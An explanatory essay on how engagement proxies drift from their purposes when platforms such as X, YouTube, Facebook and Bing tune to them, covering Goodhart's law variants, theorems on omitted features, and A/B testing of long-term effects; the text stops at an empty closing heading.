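# Proxy metrics in platform tuning, and whose goal the tuning loop serves

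## What is a tuning loop, and where do goals enter it?

A tuning loop is the cycle by which a company adjusts an online platform. Staff change part of it, measure a number, and keep the change if the number goes up. Social networks tune the order of posts in a feed this way, shops tune prices, phone apps tune notifications, and AI companies tune chatbots. The term covers the people who run the cycle as well as the software.

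The number usually stands in for something harder to measure. A streaming company would like to know whether a subscriber gets good value and will still be paying in five years. It can't measure either tonight, but it can record hours watched. A measure's purpose is what people want it to stand for, such as value to users or long-run profit. A proxy is the measurable quantity they use instead. On social media the usual proxy is engagement, meaning recorded user behaviour such as clicks, comments, shares, return visits and time spent. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Narayanan, 2023) explains the practical reason for this choice. A company may care about ad revenue or contented users, but it has no good way to trace how showing one post to one person affects either, while it can immediately record what that person did with the post.

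Proxy drift occurs when the gap between a proxy and its purpose widens as people keep tuning a system to the proxy. For example, before 2012 YouTube ranked videos by how often people clicked on them, and misleading thumbnails spread until the company switched to watch time. A proxy that was poor from the start has a gap but no drift, so a single snapshot of a platform can reveal a gap without showing whether it has grown.

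### The feed on Twitter, now X

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of 806 Twitter users recruited in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten posts Twitter's ranking algorithm picked for each person, and the researchers added the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the posts in shuffled order. The algorithm's picks expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility across political lines (by 0.24) than the chronological posts. Participants wanted the algorithm's political posts less than the chronological ones (by 0.18), but across all posts they slightly preferred the algorithm's (by 0.06). Twitter had also run its own A/B tests, randomised experiments that show two versions of a product to different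 users and compare a metric. In those tests, the algorithm's feed kept people on the platform longer.

Elon Musk, who owned X, said in 2023 that it should optimise "unregretted true human user minutes", as Gizmodo reported. In January 2025 he gave the goal as "unregretted user-seconds", complained of negativity that "technically grows user time", and promised an adjustment, according to Social Media Today (2025). Nineteen months later, *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (Bonk, 2026) reported new research that found the feed still favoured posts that provoke anger, although no executive had announced a plan for an angrier feed.

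When Musk polled users in 2023 on whether their feed had improved over six months, about half said it had. The exact split is uncertain because the shares Gizmodo printed add up to more than 100%, and people who answer Musk's polls are not a random sample. Still, many people were getting political posts they said they did not want, on a platform whose owner said he did not want them either. To work out who did want them, we need to know where goals can enter the loop.

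### From one prediction to the stock market

The innermost part of the loop is a set of statistical models. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) explains that software usually removes forbidden items first, then cuts the remainder to around 500 plausible candidates, ranks them, and reshuffles the top of the list for variety. The ranking step uses models that estimate how likely a user is to like a post, comment on it, share it and so on. Engineers train these models on past behaviour solely to predict accurately, so correctly predicting a furious reply counts as much as correctly predicting a friendly one.

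People choose what the models predict. The version of X's code that PPC Land described in January 2026 predicts fifteen actions, from likes, replies and time spent looking at a post to muting, blocking and reporting its author. Convenience strongly influences these choices. Narayanan quotes YouTube researchers who in 2016 trained on completed views rather than thumbs-up ratings and surveys because they had orders of magnitude more data on views.

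A formula then turns the predictions into a single score for each post. In its simplest form it is a weighted sum:

score = (weight for likes × probability of a like) + (weight for comments × probability of a comment) + …

The feed shows the highest scores first. Suppose post A has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment, while post B has a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a comment. The weight on likes stays at 1.

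| | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score if comments weigh 1 | Score if comments weigh 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.34 |

Post A ranks first when the weights are equal, but B overtakes it once the weight on comments passes 3, so B ranks first at a weight of 10. The users and predictions are the same, but because someone edited one number, the system now promotes posts that start conversations or arguments over posts that people quietly like.

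Companies often edit these numbers. In August 2026, Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* carried a TechCrunch report that X was publishing its ranking code, including the weights. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* has followed the releases since. The weight on a predicted tap of "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −47.52, then −52.272, −53.07 and, in December, −55.72. A like has a weight of 0.708, so a given chance of "not interested" now lowers a post's score by almost 79 times as much as the same chance of a like raises it. The first two changes each increased the penalty by exactly 10%, so they look more like trial adjustments than new estimates of how much an unwanted post bothers people.

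To set the weights, *Choosing the Right Weights* (2023) proposes three tests for each behaviour: how faithfully it signals that the user valued the item, how hard it is for content producers to manipulate, and how noisy predictions of it are. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (2020) tried to learn the first from data on millions of Twitter users. It took a click on "See less often" as a sign that the user did not value a post and inferred from that what other behaviours implied. It found that a retweet was stronger evidence of value than a reply, and a reply stronger than a click. Yet in the code that Twitter published in 2023, a reply carried the same weight as 27 retweets, if we take at face value a file that the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics discussed. The comparison is rough, since a weight may also have to make up for how rarely people reply, but it suggests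 that whoever set Twitter's weights was after something besides how much the user valued the post. Replies may be worth more to the company because they bring a second person back to the platform.

Thorburn and colleagues stress that no real platform ranks by engagement alone. Platforms also penalize likely spam or low-quality news, for instance, and Meta adds predictions drawn from surveys that ask people whether a post was "worth your time". Feeds can also change without anyone intending it. In July 2026 X repaired a fault that may have been filling the main feed with accounts its users did not follow, according to MediaPost's *X* (2026).

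Thorburn and colleagues name Google and LinkedIn as companies that have let an algorithm, rather than a person, choose the weights to raise one overriding metric, such as retention (the share of users who keep coming back). People then choose the tests by which the company judges its changes.

Here the thing that counts is the launch metric, the number or small set of numbers by which a company decides whether to release a change it has tested. A typical test gives the change to a random group of users and compares how many of them open the app on a given day with the figure for everyone else. Software can automate part of the cycle, running the comparisons and adjusting the system on the results. Product managers and analysts usually hold the decision, and it can override a goal that other staff have built into the ranking. Narayanan recounts that in early 2021 Facebook surveyed users to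 train a model that recognised posts "bad for the world". The first version did suppress objectionable posts, but people opened the app less often, and Facebook released a weaker one. (Whether such experiments measure the right thing over a long enough period is a separate problem.)

The teams that run the tests have targets. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) points out that people working in teams choose and evaluate the objectives, so the way those teams work helps to determine what the system does. If a manager tells a team to raise comments by 5% this half-year and its bonuses depend on it, its members have a reason to favour changes that raise comments, whatever they privately think of comments. The engineers mostly cannot change the target, though managers can. Habit has some of the same effect, even without bonuses. In *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About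 the Ranking Algorithms*, Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin published an internal Facebook presentation from 2018. Its author asked whether ranking was good at all and remarked that the question felt "slightly blasphemous". The author wrote that staff took ranking's value on faith because so many experiments had favoured it.

Executives decide which metrics the teams try to improve. In October 2023 Musk posted, "Our algorithm tries to optimize time spent on X" (quoted in Axios' *Musk says X discourages links in posts*, 2023). Three months later he celebrated a graph showing a seven-day average of 360.7 billion total seconds spent on the platform, as Robison (2024) reported in Fortune. The goal no longer included whether users regretted that time. None of the fifteen predicted actions records regret either, though "not interested", muting and blocking come close. By October 2026, according to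 IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026), Musk was promising models that better predict viewing time and whether people read a post to the end. Finishing a post may be a better sign of value than replying to it in anger, but people also read quarrels to the end.

Executives in turn answer to investors and watch their rivals. Advertising pays for most large social networks, and an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that companies tune feeds to session length and return visits because these measure attention they can sell. Meta warns investors in its filings that revenue may suffer if users become less engaged. Cameron and colleagues recall that the company lost hundreds of billions of dollars in market value in February 2022, after reports that its count of active users had fallen for the first time. TikTok's success with a feed that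 depends little on whom the user follows also put pressure on Instagram and Facebook to build something similar. Revenue, share price and market share are what matter at this outer level, and no one person can change that. Investors can sell their shares and regulators can forbid certain practices, but neither group sets the weights in the ranking system.

A subscription business faces a milder form of the same ambiguity. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) estimate that Netflix's engagement would fall by 12% if it recommended only popular titles. They treat engagement and variety of viewing as "strong proxies" for the value of recommendations to the firm, because both are associated with satisfaction and retention, but they decline to make precise claims about the value to users. The same proxy can therefore be a good measure of value to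 the firm and a doubtful measure of value to users.

Users are missing from most of this list. They supply the behaviour the models learn from and can tap "not interested", but they do not choose the weights or the launch metric. One exception is MySky, a feed for the social network Bluesky that lets people inspect and change their own ranking (DiResta and Kramer, 2026, *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*).

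### Three gaps

Complaints that a platform "optimises for the wrong thing" run together three different gaps.

A metric can depart from what executives intend. In January 2025 Musk complained that user time was growing but the part of it he said he wanted was not. A metric can also depart from what users want. For the political posts in the study by Milli and colleagues, time on the platform and people's stated preferences pointed in opposite directions. In December 2026 Spider's Web's *Użytkownicy X angażują się coraz mocniej* (2026) likewise noted that X's improving usage figures need not mean that its users are satisfied. Executives can also intend something that users do not want, even when no metric is faulty. When Instagram moved its feed towards recommended content, users protested so loudly that the company reversed some of the changes.

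A gap between any two of the metric, the executives' intention and users' wishes means there is at least one other gap. If the metric matches the executives' intention exactly but not users' wishes, then executives and users want different things, and a better metric of the same intention will not help. If executives want just what users want, a metric that fails one fails both. Evidence that users dislike a feed shows that something is wrong, but not whether the measurement or the intention is at fault, and people who blame "the algorithm" are often looking at the same evidence as people who blame the company.

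There are three possible answers to whose goal the loop pursues. The goal may belong to the firm, either because the executives hold it or because the company is a group agent, an organisation that acts on its own goals and beliefs. It may instead belong to the loop, or to the metric at its centre, and differ from what anybody in the company wants. This second answer leaves open whether the loop has a goal in its own right or only a derived goal, the kind a thermostat has because somebody made it to keep a room warm. Or the goal may belong to no one. Engineers, managers, executives, investors and users each respond to their immediate circumstances, and together they produce a feed that none of them wanted, much as drivers produce a traffic jam.

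## Why does a proxy come apart from its purpose when a system is tuned to it?

This problem is usually called Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once a government relies on it for control. The better-known wording comes from Marilyn Strathern's 1997 criticism of university audits: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Neither wording explains why this happens, and people now apply the law to several different failures. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Its examples are mostly about wind speeds and school tests, but each mechanism has a counterpart on platforms.

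### Four mechanisms

The regressional mechanism needs nothing more than an imperfect measure. Suppose a video app tests many changes to its feed. Each change affects watch time partly because it affects how much users get out of the app, and partly for unrelated reasons such as chance or a well-placed cliffhanger. Call the unrelated part noise, and measure everything from its average:

proxy = purpose + noise

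A team that picks the change with the highest watch time picks partly for value and partly for noise. If the two are independent, follow bell curves and vary equally, a change that scores u above average should deliver only u/2 of the purpose. The two parts are statistically interchangeable, so on average each supplies half of the total. More generally:

expected purpose = u × (variance of purpose) ÷ (variance of purpose + variance of noise)

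If the noise in a metric has three times the variance of the value the team wants, a change that scores u points above average will deliver u/4 points of that value on average. If the variances are equal, the expected value is half the score, so a change that scores 2 points above average falls short by 1 and a change that scores 10 falls short by 5. The gap widens as the team selects for higher scores, and Manheim and Garrabrant hold that no one who uses an inexact metric can avoid this. Expected value still rises with the score, so a team with no better information should choose the top scorer and expect it to deliver less than its score suggests.

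Extremal failure occurs when tuning pushes the proxy into a range where its old relationship to the purpose no longer holds. Someone whose daily time on a video app rises from twenty minutes to thirty has probably found more to like, but someone who goes from five hours to six may be losing sleep. An analyst who extrapolated in a straight line from light users would predict that the sixth hour was as good as the first. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two versions of this failure. In one, the relationship was always a curve, but the analyst's data covered too little of it to show the bend. In the other, the relationship changes past some point, as when a wind gauge starts to read too low in winds above its design limit.

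Causal failure happens when a company raises the proxy in a way that doesn't advance its purpose. On a site where people choose every video, the number of videos they play is good evidence of their interest. If the company then makes the next video start by itself, the count rises but becomes much weaker evidence of interest, because it now includes videos that users didn't choose. An A/B test would correctly show that autoplay raised the count. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this kind of failure to a teacher altering grades, which raises scores without anyone learning more.

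In the adversarial case, other people influence the metric in pursuit of their own goals. Examples include the misleading thumbnails on early YouTube and the publishers who adapted their posts to Facebook's ranking. Manheim and Garrabrant connect this mechanism with Campbell's law, which holds that the more people use an indicator to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it. A company can create its own adversaries by paying people according to the metric. In a possibly legendary story, the British authorities in India offered a bounty for dead cobras, and people began farming cobras to collect it.

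The mechanisms often occur together, but they need different fixes. A less noisy survey reduces regressional failure, and data on heavy users helps with extremal failure. Neither will stop a publisher with a financial incentive from learning to game the next metric.

### What happens to the things a proxy omits

Tuning can go wrong in these ways, and *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines when it must. The paper considers a designer who gives an AI system an incomplete objective, but its mathematics applies to any process that keeps raising a number, and its worked example is a content feed.

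The model describes the world as a list of features that people want more of, so true value rises with each one. Increasing any feature also uses more of a fixed supply of resources, so past some point more of one feature requires less of another. Each feature has a floor below which it can't go. The proxy rises with the features it includes but leaves out at least one. An optimiser moves through the states that the resources allow until the proxy is as high as possible.

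In the feed example, true value is the sum of four features: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four can add up to no more than 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and the limited space on a screen. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so the designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the proxy. As the system optimises the proxy, starting from a chronological or random feed, true value rises for a while, levels off and then drops quickly. The same thing happens whichever two features the designers choose. If no feature can fall below zero, the best feed has 5 of each, for a total of 20. The feed that maximises the proxy has about 7.07 each of revenue and engagement quality and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1.

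Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this pattern is general. If the process settles on a final state, every omitted feature is at its floor there. If the final feed still had some diversity above the floor, the optimiser could cut diversity slightly without lowering the proxy, then raise the proxy by using the freed budget to increase revenue. That feed would therefore not maximise the proxy. The argument does not depend on the optimisation algorithm.

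However, a feature at its floor may be no great loss. If people hardly cared about diversity, a feed without any could still be excellent. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add a condition called Compactness. It requires that, for any level of value, the set of states that are within budget and at least that good be closed and bounded. Roughly, if you change the world far enough in any direction, you either run out of budget or reach a bad state. They prove that when Compactness holds, maximising the proxy eventually pushes true value below any given level, provided the floor of an omitted feature is low enough.

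The proof also assumes that the optimiser can cut one feature without losing any of the others, which doesn't fully hold for platforms. A feed that bored everyone would collect few clicks, so a company that wants clicks can't let quality fall to its minimum. The theorem is a better guide to things that users don't notice at the time, such as accuracy or lost sleep, than to things that make them close the app.

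### When is the loss a real one?

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), accepts the theorem about omitted features but thinks Compactness is the wrong explanation of the harm. A small example shows why. Two features matter, x and y. Neth suggests happiness and beauty; for a feed, one might think of how entertaining it is and how accurate. True value is x + y. The proxy is x alone. Neither feature can go below zero, and the budget is

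2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

so each further unit of a feature costs twice as much as the one before. The best affordable state splits the budget evenly, with x and y both about 3.32, and is worth 6.64. The proxy is highest when y is zero and x is about 4.25, and that state is worth only 4.25.

Whether tuning does harm depends on the starting point. A feed that starts at (3, 3) is worth 6, so maximising the proxy makes it worse. A feed that starts at (2, 2) is worth 4, and maximising the proxy leaves it slightly better off. The model does not fix the route between start and finish. Suppose the team spends any unused budget on x first and cuts y only when it has to. From (3, 3) the feed then goes through these stages:

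| Stage | x (the proxy) | y | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Spare budget used up | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| Some y traded for x | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

By the time true value has fallen back to its starting level, the proxy has made four-fifths of its total gain. Gaining the last quarter unit of x means giving up two units of y. From (2, 2), the team uses the spare budget to go straight to (4, 2), which is worth 6, and then value falls as the team moves to the same end state. If the team compared only the first and last states, it would report a small success and not learn that it had passed through a much better state.

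Compactness holds in this example, yet tuning from (2, 2) does no net harm, because y reaches its floor before true value can drop below 4. Neth concludes that the condition is too weak to explain proxy failure. It is also too strong, since it excludes every measure of value that has a lower limit. Suppose we rescale x + y so that value lies between 0 and 1, keeping the states in the same order. Maximising x from (3, 3) still leads to a worse state. But every state within budget is now worth at least 0, and if we set the floors aside, as the definition does, the set of those states has no lower bound. So Compactness fails, although nothing about the harm has changed.

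Neth offers two replacements:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every affordable state where true value is at its highest, at least one omitted feature is above its floor.
- **Actual Balance:** some omitted feature is above its floor today, and every affordable state with that feature at its floor is worse than today's.

Maximising the proxy pushes every feature the proxy omits to its minimum. If Minimal Balance holds, the result can't be the best state, and if Actual Balance holds, the result is worse than the starting state. In the example, Minimal Balance holds from any starting point. The best state without y is worth 4.25, so Actual Balance holds at (3, 3), which is worth more than that, and fails at (2, 2), which isn't.

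These conditions also require less measurement than Compactness, which needs a numerical scale of value. Nobody has such a scale for what users get from a feed. Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states from worse to better, and Minimal Balance requires only that some states be best.

Actual Balance assumes much of what it sets out to prove. If we grant that any state with a feature at its minimum is worse than the present, little remains to argue once we know that tuning drives the feature there. The argument is still useful because it shows that a critic of a platform has to name something the proxy omits and argue that no gain in engagement could make up for losing all of it. That claim seems plausible for accuracy in a news feed but much less so for variety in a playlist of background music.

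In the model, the proxy counts some of the things people value and misses others. Hardly anyone values a click for its own sake, but Neth notes that the theorem still covers engagement, because the proof only requires the proxy to increase with its own features. If the purpose is x and the proxy is an unrelated y, then x is the omitted feature, and maximising y reduces x to its minimum.

### Rats, videos and the market

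In these models an optimiser adjusts features directly. A platform mostly works through other people. It gives reach to posts and income to creators, and its managers set targets for teams. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) offers a general account of such arrangements, drawn from neuroscience, economics and ecology. A regulator has a goal it cannot observe well, so it rewards or selects agents according to a proxy. The paper opens with Hanoi in 1902, where French officials paid for dead rats and later, when the corpses became a nuisance, for tails alone. Rats without tails began to appear in the streets, and some residents bred rats for the bounty. When the scheme ended, the breeders released their rats.

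John and colleagues argue that a proxy comes under pressure to fail when it has consequences for the agents and there are many ways to raise it that do nothing for the goal. The agents then find those ways, which often take less effort. Lincoln Electric once paid its typists by the keystroke, and some reportedly spent their lunch hours tapping a single key. But agents don't have to be clever or act on purpose, or even be alive. In the social media entry in the paper's table of examples, the company is the regulator, clicks and time on the platform are the proxy, and the agents are the videos. Videos that get clicks spread, whatever the reason, and the rest disappear.

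On this account, a regulator can rarely do without a proxy, because it has to choose without seeing the goal directly or foreseeing every consequence of what it rewards. A company choosing between two versions of a feed needs to rank them, and a consistent ranking amounts to a single score, however many measures go into it.

John and colleagues use "failure" to mean that a proxy diverges from its goal, often only partially. Grades can inflate for decades and still distinguish strong students from weak ones. Some proxies are hard to fake because they have a direct causal link to the goal, as biologists assume certain animal signals do. The regulator may also be under pressure. If a sales department rewards staff for the number of calls they make, and they respond with short, useless calls, revenue falls and managers have a reason to step in. If managers don't, the firm may go bankrupt. The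 market thus restrains the firm, which restrains its departments, which restrain their teams.

This restraint applies to platforms, but only to a limited extent. If a launch metric tracked profit poorly, the company would eventually lose money, and someone would probably fix the metric. The market does not protect users in the same way where their interests differ from the company's profits. John and colleagues acknowledge this when they describe pollution as a cost that prices leave out and cite firms that profit from their customers' addictive habits. A proxy can therefore track revenue for years while becoming a worse measure of value to users.

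Fixing a proxy may also prompt agents to adapt to the new one. John and colleagues call this cycle a "proxy treadmill": agents find ways to produce the proxy with less effort, the regulator changes its demands, and the agents adapt again. YouTube's move from clicks to watch time was one step in such a cycle, since it gave creators a new metric to study.

The journal printed twenty commentaries on the article by John and colleagues. The philosopher Tuomas Pernu asked whose desires determine whether something has failed, since the same outcome can be a failure for one system and a success for another. In addiction, for example, the person suffers while the brain's dopamine system works as it should. The biologist Peter Nonacs raised a similar objection about peacocks. If a peahen's goal is to have many grandchildren, a showy tail predicts that accurately, so there is no failure to explain.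 John and colleagues replied that proxy failure is always relative to a chosen regulator, goal and set of agents, and that there is no single correct choice.

That reply is reasonable, but it doesn't resolve a dispute about a social network. The table of examples lists entertainment as a possible goal of social media. A commentary by the psychologist Claire Robertson and three colleagues proposed that platforms add a prominent button for "I don't want to see content like this". John and colleagues supported the idea but warned that companies might refuse it because their goal is profit, not satisfied users. They acknowledged that they had switched frames. If the goal is profit, a hostile feed that holds people's attention may be a success, though it would be a failure if the goal were entertainment. We can apply the theory of proxy failure to either goal, so we can't use it to determine which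 one a company has.

Several commentators also gave examples of proxies that were poor from the start. In response, John and colleagues distinguished "open" failure, where a proxy is bad for reasons unrelated to tuning, from "closed" failure, where tuning makes it worse. Only closed failure is proxy drift. The distinction matters because a company may benefit from relying more on a crude but stable proxy, while relying more on one that tuning has corrupted will usually make things worse.

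### Three remedies

One remedy is to keep changing the proxy. In Neth's example, when the feed has reached (4, 2), a little extra budget yields four times as much y as x, so the team should stop raising x and start raising y. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose a procedure for this. At regular intervals, the team works out how much true value a unit of budget adds when spent on each feature. It then builds the next proxy from the features where that gain is largest and smallest, and holds everything else constant. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a system run this way converges on the best state the budget allows, given Compactness and some further assumptions about the shape of the value and cost functions. Neth objects that people use a proxy because they lack the knowledge this procedure requires. Someone has to measure every feature, know what each is worth at the margin, and keep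 the features left out of the proxy from changing. The objection is sound, but it weakens the guarantee more than the case for revising proxies. A company that revises its metrics every year on partial evidence may still do better than one that never does.

Another remedy is to use several proxies at once, as with Meta's use of "worth your time" surveys alongside engagement. Neth agrees that this helps but points out that all the proxies can omit the same hard-to-measure feature. John and colleagues add that a company that combines its measures into one score still has only one proxy. But they accept their commentators' point that the weaknesses of different measures may offset one another, which would slow the failure. They also take seriously a more radical proposal to have separate teams pursue separate proxies that need not agree. That seems easier for a company with many products than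 for one with a single feed.

Neth prefers to stop early, a policy called "chill optimization" in the paper. The designer builds the best proxy they can, raises it until true value starts to fall, then looks for a better proxy and begins again. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several papers that also propose limiting how hard a system optimises an objective that may be wrong. Economists who study pay have reached a related conclusion, that an employer should attach weaker rewards to a measure that employees can distort.

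Stopping early requires the least knowledge of the three, since the team only has to know whether true value is rising or falling. Even that is hard to tell, because the effects of a change may take months to appear, and value may fall for reasons unrelated to tuning, such as an ugly election campaign that makes feeds less pleasant. Stopping early also doesn't guarantee an improvement, because value may start to fall with the first change.

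Neth's policy also assumes that whoever sees the decline is willing to stop. Neth mentions that institutions may have reasons to carry on but leaves them outside the model, though they are central on platforms. Facebook's model of posts "bad for the world" gave the company a rough signal of the kind the policy needs, and it still chose the weaker version.

### How soon does it happen?

The theorems describe the state that optimisation eventually approaches, and Neth says plainly that they imply nothing about speed without further assumptions about the route. In the worked example, the team used up its spare budget before cutting y, so the feed stayed above its starting value for most of the optimisation. A team that cut y first would have done harm at once and ended in the same state. A real company may never get near that state, because it changes its metrics, loses users to a rival or runs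 out of changes to test.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that small enough steps are sure to raise true value if the optimiser wastes nothing and the proxy consists of the features that matter most at the margin. People therefore have to revise the proxy before the system has moved too far, and whether they can depends on how fast they review it relative to how fast the system is tuned. A company that ships changes every week but reviews its metric once a year is poorly placed to do this.

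In the example, the early gains in x caused no loss elsewhere, while the last quarter of a unit caused a loss far larger than the gain. If platforms resemble the example in this respect, which is an empirical question, the gains to distrust are the small, hard-won ones that come after years of tuning. A manager who watched only x, however, would see it rise from 3 to 3.58, then to 4, then to 4.25, and could not tell that the total had been falling since x reached 3.58.

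## Can experiments show whether the proxy still works?

A manager who sees only the proxy could try to learn what it misses by experiment. An A/B test divides users at random, so a difference between the groups that is too large to be chance must come from the change being tested. But the test covers only what the company measures while the test runs, usually for days or weeks. If the company waited years to see which subscribers stayed, the product would have changed many times in the meantime.

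A surrogate outcome is an early measurement that stands in for a later one. Medical researchers, for instance, may track blood pressure because waiting for heart attacks would take too long. A change can improve a surrogate that correlates with the purpose and still serve the purpose less well, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

Suppose the average user has 10 sessions a month on a search engine and types 2 queries in each, for a total of 20 queries. A new version gives worse results, so people now need 2.5 queries per session and come back only 9 times. Total queries rise by 12.5%, to 22.5, while sessions fall by 10%. Before the change, an analyst could have found, correctly, that people who typed more queries were happier with the search engine, since people who like it use it more. That correlation reflects differences between users, whereas the new version raised queries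 by making each answer harder to find.

In a well-known medical case, doctors prescribed drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats after heart attacks because these heartbeats predict death. In 1989 a randomised trial found that two of the drugs increased deaths.

### The Bing bug

Something close to the search example happened at Bing, Microsoft's search engine. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a bug in an experiment that gave users very poor results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People searched again because the first results were poor, and they clicked on more ads because the ads now looked relevant by comparison. The two main long-term goals of Bing's executives were a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search. The paper notes that if short-term metrics were a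 fair guide to those goals, Bing should have deliberately made its results worse.

The team broke the query count into parts:

queries per month = users × sessions per user × queries per session

An experiment's design fixes the number of users in each group, so that number can't show which version is better. Queries per session is ambiguous because a fall may mean that people found their answer quickly or gave up. That leaves sessions per user, which Bing made a key component of its launch metric on the assumption that satisfied people come back more often.

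A 2013 blog post from Bing describes a similar rule in use. Engineers added links that raised revenue but worsened user engagement measures, probably because the links took up more of the page. The engineers then showed fewer ads per query. The links still brought in tens of millions of dollars a year, with no net effect on the engagement measures.

The Bing bug is stronger evidence against counting queries than for counting sessions. Kohavi and colleagues inferred that users would eventually leave, but Bing could have measured that loss only by continuing to serve bad results. Failed searches can also raise the session count, because someone who doesn't find an answer today may try again tomorrow.

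Running a test longer does not always help either. For several of Bing's key metrics, the margin of error did not shrink as an experiment went on. Early trends can also mislead. If the measured effect of a feature climbs for four days, the team may conclude that users are warming to it, but such a climb is often due to chance while there is little data.

### YouTube gives up on clicks

YouTube's staff saw that clicks were a failing proxy by watching how people used the site. In early 2011 Cristos Goodrow took charge of YouTube's search and recommendations, and the team trained its models to maximise clicks. Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* reports that views surged, but that people were often hopping quickly between videos that suited them poorly. In a 2021 post for YouTube, Goodrow gave the example of a tennis fan who wants footage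 of a Wimbledon match and clicks through several videos of people talking about it in their bedrooms. Those unwanted videos still added to the view count, much as failed searches at Bing added to its query count.

YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (March 2012) announced that suggestions would depend more on time watched. The company extended the change to search in October. Views fell by 20% as soon as recommendations began using watch time. A team judged on views would not have released the change to recommendations, so managers first had to decide that views were the wrong metric.

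YouTube summed up its search tests as "less clicking, more watching", which confirms that the new ranking increased watch time, as intended. The tests alone could not establish that this was an improvement. That conclusion also depended on the company's view that people who watch more are happier with what they find. In the post that put forward this view, YouTube also gave a commercial motive: households were watching several hours of television a day, so it had plenty of room to grow.

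Fortune (2019) reported that critics inside and outside YouTube thought watch time rewarded outlandish and offensive videos, and that the company was working on a measure of "quality watch time". In 2021 Goodrow wrote that "not all watchtime is equal" and described a measure that counted only viewing that people rated highly in surveys. Watch time and quality measures do not always conflict. When YouTube demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months, compared with leaving them alone. A test lasting a few days could easily have missed an effect this small.

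### Waiting for users to learn

Bing and YouTube each replaced one short-term number with another, while Google's search advertising team tried to measure the slow effect of a change directly. People's response to a change shifts as they get used to it. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) separates two patterns: novelty, when early enthusiasm wears off, and primacy, when use grows as people adapt. Google was interested in "ads blindness", when people who have seen too many poor ads learn to ignore all ads.

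Extra ads bring extra clicks at once because there is more to click on. The change in users' habits is much smaller, and a holiday season or an unrelated update can hide it. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, solved this problem by comparing groups while both were seeing the same page. Suppose one group sees extra ads for three months while another sees the usual number, and then both see the usual number. If the first group now clicks less than the second, the cause must be what its members learned.

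That method produces no result until the three months are over. To follow the learning as it happened, the team drew a fresh random sample of ordinary users each day and showed them the extra ads for that day only. Each day's sample and the long-exposed group saw the same ads that day and differed only in what they had seen before.

For ten different changes to Google's ads, the learning roughly followed a curve that flattens out:

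change in willingness to click after t days = L × (1 − e^(−kt))

Here L is the eventual change and k is the speed of learning. Because k was about the same in all ten cases, analysts can estimate L before users have finished learning.

Suppose, for example, that extra ads raise clicks by 5% on the first day, but users' willingness to click eventually falls by 8%, with half of that fall in the first 45 days.

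| Day | Fall in willingness to click | Clicks compared with no extra ads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +5.0% |
| 14 | 1.6% | +3.4% |
| 59 | 4.8% | 0% |
| Long run | 8.0% | −3.4% |

A company that stopped the test after two weeks would release a change that eventually loses it money.

Each of Google's studies took about three months, so the team used them to build a model that predicts the long-run effect from measures available immediately. Blindness depended on the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) measures that quality by how relevant the ad was and how good the page it links to was. In 2011 Google changed its ad auction to take account of an ad's long-term effect on users. It later cut ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for users and for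 the business. This is the company's own account, and the model is based on few studies. The team also found the effects of changing the page's appearance much harder to predict than the effects of changing the ads.

An average gain can also hide the loss from users who leave. Simionato, Tonon and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing*, consider a streaming service that puts ads between videos. They took two weeks of click records from 41,768 real users, added a burst of extra ad clicks that faded, and made simulated users who saw the ads quit faster. Over 100 runs, a standard analysis of the first week showed an average gain of 0.32 on their click measure. The long-run estimate for users who stayed was only 0.02, and the total over users' remaining time on the service fell by 0.70. Because the researchers added the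 departures, the simulation shows that a standard analysis can miss such a loss, but not how often ads drive viewers away.

### Predicting the long run

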